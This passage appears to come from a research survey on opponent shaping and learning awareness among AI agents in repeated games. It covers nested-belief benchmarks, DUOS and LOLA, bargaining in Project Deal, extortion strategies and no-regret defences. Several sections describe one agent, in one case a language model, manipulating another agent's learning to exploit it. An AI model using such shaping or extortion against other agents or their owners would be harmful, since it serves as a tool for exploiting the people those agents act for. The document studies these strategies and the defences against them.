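The model had particular trouble identifying tit-for-tat. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model misidentified it, the model had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. As mutual defections filled the ten-round record that the model could see, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player who always defects, and defected in response. Since tit-for-tat copies its opponent, the model's own defections produced the evidence that misled it. Cooperating once would have exposed the error, but watching more rounds of mutual defection would not have helped.

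Misidentifying an opponent did little harm when it led to the same action as a correct identification. The model identified a random opponent only 26% of the time, but it still gave the best action, defection, an average probability of 87%.

Newer models still struggle with nested beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on stories in which characters see different events, with questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. Each added layer of belief depends on a different event. Four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on questions with one layer and 20.0% on questions with four. GPT-6 Sol fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. If each layer independently had a 73.5% chance of being right, accuracy with four layers would be 29%, so the actual decline was somewhat steeper.

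Here the stories contain all the necessary information, so a better procedure can fix the problem. You et al. had a language model turn each story into a list of who saw what and who knew about it. A short program then looked up the answer. Average accuracy over one to five layers was 76.6%, compared with 55.2% when the models reasoned step by step in words. The method also used 20 to 39 times fewer tokens than approaches that called the model repeatedly. For this task, how the models organised the information mattered more than how much text they generated.

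Results from games also favour structured methods. In *SOM*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o agents in a game where players choose a number from 1 to 100 and whoever is closest to 80% of the average wins. An agent using a recursive reasoning method won 84% of games against plain GPT-4o but only 42% against a group that mixed several reasoning methods. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's fixed assumptions about depth. But the same agent averaged 43% against those methods one at a time, so the mixed group may have been a stronger opponent than plain GPT-4o.

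Their own method builds a diagram of how the opponent's observations lead to beliefs and actions, and revises it as the opponent moves. It won 64% of games against the mixed group. In a separate comparison, adding the opponent's intermediate beliefs to the diagram raised the win rate from 19% to 51%, the largest gain from any single component.

The negotiation experiments by Liu and colleagues also support using computation to model the opponent explicitly. Their simulation method kept its advantage against opponents that used three other techniques for adapting between negotiations. Their bound on the simulation's errors limits the payoff lost by planning with it, so a slightly wrong model causes only a slight loss within a single negotiation.

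There is less evidence that more general forms of extra capacity help. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that neither larger models nor standard reasoning enhancements reliably improve strategic behaviour in social settings. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft about the older Qwen2.5 family, found that a model's size set its level of reasoning and that the model did not revise this level during a repeated game. People's contributions to a shared pot decline over ten rounds, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose.

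*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that a reasoning model's level depends on its computing budget, context length and training data. If so, cheaper computation could raise the highest level a model can reach. In Zhang and Sarkar's experiments, though, the models mainly struggled to work out which level they needed.

### Considering several types of opponent

An agent can consider several types of opponent, give each a probability, and update the probabilities as the opponent moves. Mu and colleagues built agents that did this for partners at levels 0, 1 and 2. One version always assumed its partner was the type with the fewest wrong predictions. Another used the Hedge algorithm to pick a type at random, favouring those with fewer wrong predictions.

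Both versions worked well with partners of a fixed level, scoring at least 70 of 75 points in the two-option game. When two adaptive agents met, the pair that always followed the best predictor scored 0, because both agents kept adjusting in ways that failed to match. The Hedge pair averaged 68 points when the agents could see only the last move and 64 when they could see counts of all past moves. The agents needed to stop adjusting in sync with each other, and Hedge's random choices let them do so.

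Adding more types takes more computation, since the agent has to simulate each one. It adds less to the amount of experience needed. Over T rounds with N types, Hedge's total shortfall compared with always trusting the best type is at most proportional to

√(T log N)

Going from 3 types to 3,000 takes about 1,000 times as much computation but raises this bound only 2.7-fold. Cheaper computation therefore helps an agent consider a wider range of opponents. The agent could compare many shallow types, with different payoffs and learning rules, instead of nesting one model more deeply.

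The guarantee compares the agent only with the best type on its list, so it helps little if every type on the list predicts badly. It also takes the partner's moves as given, so it doesn't count what the agent could have gained by leading the partner to behave differently. A longer list can also make prediction harder, which is the informational problem that Devaine and colleagues found in hide and seek.

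*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) is more optimistic. It proves that agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and learn to best-respond eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium in infinitely repeated games, and argues that reasoning language models can meet these conditions. But the result concerns long-run play, and reaching an equilibrium does not give the deeper of two agents an advantage.

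### Falling back on safe play

When no model of the opponent seems reliable, an agent can switch to a strategy that guarantees some minimum payoff. *SAGE* (2026) describes a language-model agent that starts from equilibrium play and departs from it when it has evidence about the opponent's type. In one round of the bidding game Goofspiel, the prize was worth 1, and the equilibrium strategy was to bid 1 in 91% of cases. The agent was 99.9% confident that its opponent always bid the value of the prize, so it bid 2 and won.

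An agent that protects itself against a wrong prediction gains less from a right one. Suppose a seeker predicts that the hider will choose tails. It acts on this prediction in a randomly chosen share w of rounds and tosses a coin in the rest. If the prediction is right, the seeker gains w a round on average, but if the hider always chooses heads, it loses w. So a seeker that limits its average loss to 0.2 a round can gain at most 0.2 a round. Faster computation doesn't change this trade-off, although it can help an agent find the safe strategy in a large game.

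Safe play gives up more reward when players can gain by working together. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, always defecting guarantees at least −2 a round but misses the −1 that mutual cooperation would bring. In the coordination game of Mu and colleagues, an agent that chooses at random averages 37.5 points whatever its partner does, half of what a well-matched pair earns.

An agent can reduce this loss by playing safe only when its opponent's behaviour looks wrong. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that face opponents with deeper models than their own. Such an agent can't represent what the deeper opponent is doing, but it can notice that the opponent's behaviour doesn't fit any type it knows. It then switches to a policy that doesn't depend on its beliefs about the opponent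 and acts as a credible threat.

The shallower agent protected itself without matching its opponent's depth. In both a zero-sum game and a game with partly shared interests, this led to more equal outcomes and less exploitation by the deeper agent, which therefore has less to gain from reasoning one level deeper.

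## How populations of AI agents are selected

Companies decide which AI agents exist, how many copies run and when those copies learn. Deeper learning awareness could therefore take little computation and raise an agent's payoff without spreading, or spread for reasons that have little to do with its payoff. The argument from cheap computation assumes instead that agents multiply according to their payoffs, as organisms do in the replicator equation.

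### Training once for many copies

An animal uses energy on its brain throughout its life, and so does each of its offspring. A developer trains a model once and can then run many copies. According to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips, while a running copy needs only a few dozen. Because all the copies share one training run, developers can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person.

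Suppose deeper awareness adds F to the cost of training and v to the cost of running each negotiation. If all the copies together take part in N negotiations, the added cost per negotiation is

c = F/N + v

If the deeper agent gains g per negotiation, it breaks even after N = F/(g − v) negotiations, where F is the training cost and v is the running cost per negotiation. If F is $1 million, v is 1 cent and g is 5 cents, the developer needs 25 million negotiations to break even. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, the developer needs only about 2 million.

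In most evolutionary models, a newcomer's cost is the same whether its type is rare or common. A rare type of AI agent costs more per copy because its training cost is spread over fewer copies. This favours developers that already have many customers. They can also release a new type in large numbers at once, so it doesn't have to be profitable while it is rare.

Extra copies don't reduce v. GovAI's technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if a model uses more computation while it runs, the developer can serve fewer copies at once. An agent that simulates its opponent before every offer needs this extra computation, but a learning rule that a developer finds once and installs in every agent adds almost none.

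### What developers and customers choose

Customers choose a model for many reasons besides how well it does against rivals. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, list knowledge and reasoning, speed, reliability, access to tools, and disposition. They note that an aggressive disposition can help in negotiation but hurt in customer service. A simple way to include this is to replace the payoff v̂ of a type in the replicator equation with

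u = w v̂ + q

where q stands for all its other qualities and w for how strongly customers respond to its payoff against other agents. A deeper agent then spreads if w g + Δq exceeds its added cost, where Δq is the change in its other qualities. If w is 0.1, the advantage of 0.36 a round that M-FOS had over LOLA counts as only 0.036, and a slightly slower or less pleasant agent could lose customers despite its better results.

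Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that w can be very small. For one week, Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, in four parallel versions of the same market. In two versions, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the average price of about $20.

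The employees hardly noticed the difference between the two models, rating the fairness of their deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. People with more at stake than these colleagues in a friendly market might pay closer attention.

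Still, most people make too few deals to learn which agent bargains better. If an item's price varied by about $10 between negotiations, a seller would need roughly 220 sales with each model to reliably detect a $2.68 difference. A large retailer could collect that many in an hour. Selection for bargaining skill is therefore likely to be stronger among agents that work for companies than among those that work for individuals.

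Even customers who select for bargaining skill may not be selecting for deeper learning awareness. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models in the Qwen family got better deals as both buyers and sellers. But *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and negotiating performance across the models it tested. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the stronger of two models from the same company earned more because it was willing to delay a deal longer. Ability shifted the division of the gains by about 17 percentage points within a model family, while patience shifted it by about 40. An agent can be patient without modeling how its opponent learns, and none of these experiments measured orders of learning awareness.

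### Unequal budgets

Cheaper computation helps everyone who buys it, including those who already buy the most. Suppose each order costs b times as much as the last, as in the earlier price calculation. An agent with budget B can then afford about log(B/p)/log b orders at price p. For two agents with budgets B₁ and B₂, the gap is

log(B₁/B₂) / log b

The gap in orders of learning awareness between two agents doesn't depend on the price of computation. If one agent has a hundred times the other's budget, and each order takes ten times the computation of the one before (b = 10), it can afford two more orders at any price. The gap widens if the richer agent also increases its spending faster.

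Whether the gap matters depends on how many further orders bring a benefit. If the benefit ends at order 1, the poorer agent eventually reaches order 1 too, and the richer one gains nothing by going further. Sharp and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents in general. They expect companies to sell better reasoning at premium prices, but a "good-enough" tier may be enough for most tasks where the gains from better models taper off.

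At present, the side with the weaker agent loses money. In Project Deal, items sold for an average of $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer, compared with $18.63 when both sides used Opus. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: giving everyone a basic agent, and certifying agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability.

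Matching agents by ability would also change which agents selection favors. A deeper agent could no longer gain from playing shallower ones, so its success would depend on how well it did with agents of its own depth. LOLA agents could still spread in the prisoner's dilemma, because pairs of them score higher than pairs of naive learners. In a zero-sum game, agents matched with their equals average zero at every depth, so selection would not favor deeper agents.

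### What there is to shape in a deployed model

Opponent shaping needs an opponent that learns. Khan and colleagues point out that once the other agent stops updating, the best a shaper can do is stop shaping and exploit its fixed policy. Most deployed language models have fixed weights, but they can still adapt to their context (the text they are currently processing) and to notes they keep from earlier conversations. Weis and colleagues showed with small networks that an agent with frozen weights can still be extorted if it adapts during a game. But if the operator clears the agent's memory after each negotiation, the influence doesn't carry over to the next one.

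A developer may also use records of past negotiations to train the next version of a model. A rival could try to influence that training, but it would usually supply a tiny part of the data. If it took part in 100 of a million negotiations, its share would be 0.01%. The rival could model the developer's training procedure to any order and still have very little influence.

Garcia Segura and colleagues studied a much more favourable case for the shaper. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, and each chose its move by producing a single token. The opponent saw the rules and the previous round. After every 20-round episode, reinforcement learning adjusted the opponent's adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the fixed model. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes, and it was updated less often, to maximise its total reward over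 five episodes.

After training, each pair played 100 games. The table shows the average reward per round.

| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned nearly the maximum payoff of 4, which a player gets by defecting against a cooperator. Mutual defection earns 1. The shaper cut its own cooperation sharply, held it steady long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, then reduced it again. In the stag hunt, where naive pairs usually ended up in the worse equilibrium, the shaper led its partner to the better one, and both benefited equally.

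The shaper's extra information did not explain these results. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a naive learner a count of earlier outcomes in the same episode, and it did no better in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. It seemed to do better in Chicken, but the advantage reversed when they changed the opponent's starting tendencies.

The experiment shows that one language model can steer another's training through play alone. But the opponent retrained after every episode on games against a single rival, which few deployed models do. The shaper also faced only naive learners, so its success is evidence only for the step from order 0 to order 1.

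### A learning rule bought with computation

Lee and colleagues' work comes closest to an escalation that a developer could produce with computation. Their learning rule, DUOS, is a small neural network that changes an agent's policy after every 20-round match. It uses how often each situation came up, what the opponent did and how much the agent earned to raise or lower the agent's chance of cooperating at the start and after each of the four possible outcomes. After training, the network stays fixed, and every new agent starts with a random policy.

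The training maximised an agent's return over "lifetimes" of 100 matches. By weight, 40% of the opponents were naive learners, 40% were copies of the same rule, and the remaining 20% almost always cooperated or almost always defected. The method adds random noise to the rule's updates and reinforces the changes that lead to higher returns later in the lifetime, without ever differentiating through the opponent's learning.

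In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS and a naive learner both began by cooperating about half the time. By the 50th match, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Over all 50 matches, DUOS averaged a payoff of 3.96 a round and the naive learner 0.90, less than the 1 it would have got from mutual defection.

To test whether DUOS steered its opponent's learning, Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, and DUOS averaged 1.42. The final policy exploits a cooperative opponent but can't make an opponent cooperate, so the gain came from how DUOS changed its behaviour over time.

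Two DUOS agents cooperated in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% by the end, even when they came from separate training runs. This is partly because, in training games between copies, Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of both payoffs, which directly rewarded outcomes that were good for both.

In the prisoner's dilemma tournament, DUOS earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings but had the highest average score, 2.18. Another entrant could invade a population of DUOS agents only where the second figure in the table is higher than the first. SHAPER is Khan and colleagues' single-network method, and POLA is a variant of LOLA. Both LOLA and POLA had to infer their opponent's policy.

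| Game | Two DUOS agents | Highest score against DUOS |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 2.93 | 2.76 (LOLA) |
| **Matching pennies** | 0.00 | 0.00 (POLA) |
| **Chicken** | 2.92 | 2.54 (LOLA) |
| **Stag hunt** | 3.79 | 3.57 (M-FOS and POLA) |
| **Coin Game** | 0.014 | 0.127 (SHAPER) |

In the first four games, no other entrant would invade a population of DUOS agents, even though several beat DUOS in direct matches. In the Coin Game, SHAPER and M-FOS would both invade. DUOS used a simpler kind of rule there because the game has so many situations, and it learned almost exactly as a naive learner would.

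### Training against purpose-built exploiters

A rule that does well against existing opponents may still be vulnerable to an opponent designed to beat it. Lee and colleagues therefore put DUOS through six more rounds of training. In each round, they froze the rule and trained an exploiter to earn as much as possible against it. They then trained the rule against a mixture of the exploiters found so far, copies of itself, naive learners and fixed strategies. The exploiters had a large advantage because they could see DUOS's current policy before choosing their own.

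In matching pennies, a new exploiter could earn 0.376 a round against the original rule and 0.144 against the final one. This drop appeared in all ten training runs. DUOS beat three of its six tournament opponents before this training and all six afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, Lee and colleagues measured exploitability as how much more an exploiter earned than tit-for-tat. It fell only from 0.106 to 0.078, a change that could be due to chance, and DUOS's tournament score barely changed.

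This fits the evolutionary models, where escalation helps most reliably when one side's gain is the other's loss. The extra training also used a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues' settings imply about 410,000 simulated lifetimes for the original rule and at least 2.5 million for the six rounds, most of them used to build exploiters. Some of the improvement may have come simply from longer training or more varied opponents, since the original rule had neither.

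The final rule has the same number of parameters as the original and no additional nested assumptions, even though each exploiter responds to the current rule and the next rule responds to the exploiters. A developer pays for the rounds during training, and the agent costs no more to run afterwards. The published comparison covers only the start and the end, so it is unknown whether a seventh round would have helped as much as the first.

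Shapers can do badly when they train against too narrow a range of opponents, as happened in the game of Chicken. In this version, both players get 3 if they swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners, which swerve. Each earned more than 3.9 a round against those learners by driving straight, but when the two shapers played each other, M-FOS earned 0.06 and SHAPER 0.26.

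The version of DUOS in the Chicken tournament had trained only in the prisoner's dilemma, and it didn't give way either. When it played M-FOS, DUOS averaged 0.11 and M-FOS averaged 0.30. Naive learners earned 0.98 against each shaper, more than the shapers earned against each other. As these shapers become more common, they meet fewer opponents that yield, and selection starts to favour the naive learners again.

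### Learning less and learning safely

An agent can protect itself from shaping by leaving other agents less to influence. The simplest way is not to learn at all, like a model with fixed weights and no lasting memory. A shaper gains nothing from predicting such a model's updates, at any order, but it can still look for weaknesses in the fixed policy and may be able to practise on a copy of the model. Learning less can benefit an agent even when no other agent is trying to shape it. In some games Couto and colleagues studied, selection favoured limited sensitivity to payoffs.

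An agent can also keep learning with a rule that others can't manipulate. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) explains the difference with a game in which a leader chooses Up or Down and a learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. The leader's payoff is listed first, and ε is a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
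| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the learner always favours the action with the best total record, as Hedge approximately does. The leader plays Up for the first half of the game, so the learner plays Left. Then the leader switches to Down. Left soon loses its small lead, so the learner moves to Right, which gives the leader 2 a round. Middle would now earn the learner 1 a round, but its total still includes the losses it would have made in the first half, so it catches up only at the end of the game. Over the whole game, the leader averages almost 1 a round.

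The leader could not have averaged more than 0 with a fixed mixture of Up and Down. That 0 is the Stackelberg value, the most a leader can earn by committing to one mixture and letting the other player best-respond.

The trick fails against a learner with no swap regret. For each of its actions, such a learner checks whether another would have done better in the rounds when it used that action. Once it moves to Right, it starts a new record for those rounds. Middle immediately looks better, and the leader begins to lose 2 a round.

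*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that this protection holds in every repeated two-player game with known payoffs. Against a learner with no swap regret, no leader can average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that if a learner lacks this property, a leader can exploit it in some game. A leader facing a protected learner needs to work out its best fixed mixture only once. After that, a deeper model of the learner's updates can't raise the leader's long-run average.

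The protection may take a long time to work. In another of Hartline's examples, the Stackelberg value is 0, but a leader can average 0.5 while the learner's average regret is still only 0.005. The protection also requires stronger conditions in games with hidden information or several moves. The result assumes that each round's payoff depends only on that round's actions, so it doesn't directly cover learners that choose between whole strategies such as tit-for-tat.

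Safe learning can also prevent cooperation. If a learner treats each round of the prisoner's dilemma separately, defecting always appears to earn one point more, so a no-regret learner must eventually defect almost all the time. Other players can't exploit it or lead it to cooperate, and both sides end up earning about −2 per round. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) describes contract settings in which both sides earn more when the learner uses a rule that the other can manipulate. Selection on payoffs could therefore keep some agents open to shaping.

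### Committing first and refusing to adapt

In Chicken, an agent that visibly commits to driving straight leaves the other to choose between swerving and crashing. A deeper model of the committed agent's learning doesn't help the other agent, because the committed agent will not change. Experiments by Lee and colleagues show that refusing to yield can make a rule harder to exploit but can also lower its earnings. The DUOS rule from the prisoner's dilemma didn't yield in Chicken and had an exploitability of 0.020, while a rule trained on Chicken itself did yield and had an exploitability of 0.885. Against M-FOS, however, the yielding rule earned 0.98 and the unyielding one earned 0.11.

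Commitment works better against opponents that can still learn. M-FOS had finished its training and kept driving straight, so when DUOS also refused to yield, they crashed. Deeper learning awareness can't help either agent when both commit.

Refusing to adapt is also a defence against extortion. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, an extortioner can ensure that its gain over mutual defection is always three times its partner's. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner gets −0.71 a round and the partner gets −1.57. If the partner cooperates only half the time, the extortioner gets −1.36 and the partner gets −1.79. Cooperating less therefore lowers the partner's payoff by 0.21 a round and the extortioner's by 0.64.

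If the extortioner then accepts an equal split and both cooperate, each gets −1. Four rounds of fair play then make up for the partner's loss from ten rounds of refusal. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, identify classes of "unbending" strategies that make a fair split the extortioner's best option, which it eventually finds if it keeps trying to raise its own payoff.

People seem to do something similar. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) describes an experiment in which volunteers played against either extortionate or generous programs. The extortioners earned more than each of their human opponents, but people refused to cooperate fully with them, so they earned less than the generous programs did.

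An agent that never changes its strategy benefits from its opponent's learning without having to model it. This defence has less effect on an extortioner that is also fixed, because nothing the partner does will change the extortioner's demands. A developer that releases millions of copies of such an extortioner would still receive the lower payoffs and, if it measured them, would have a reason to change the next version.
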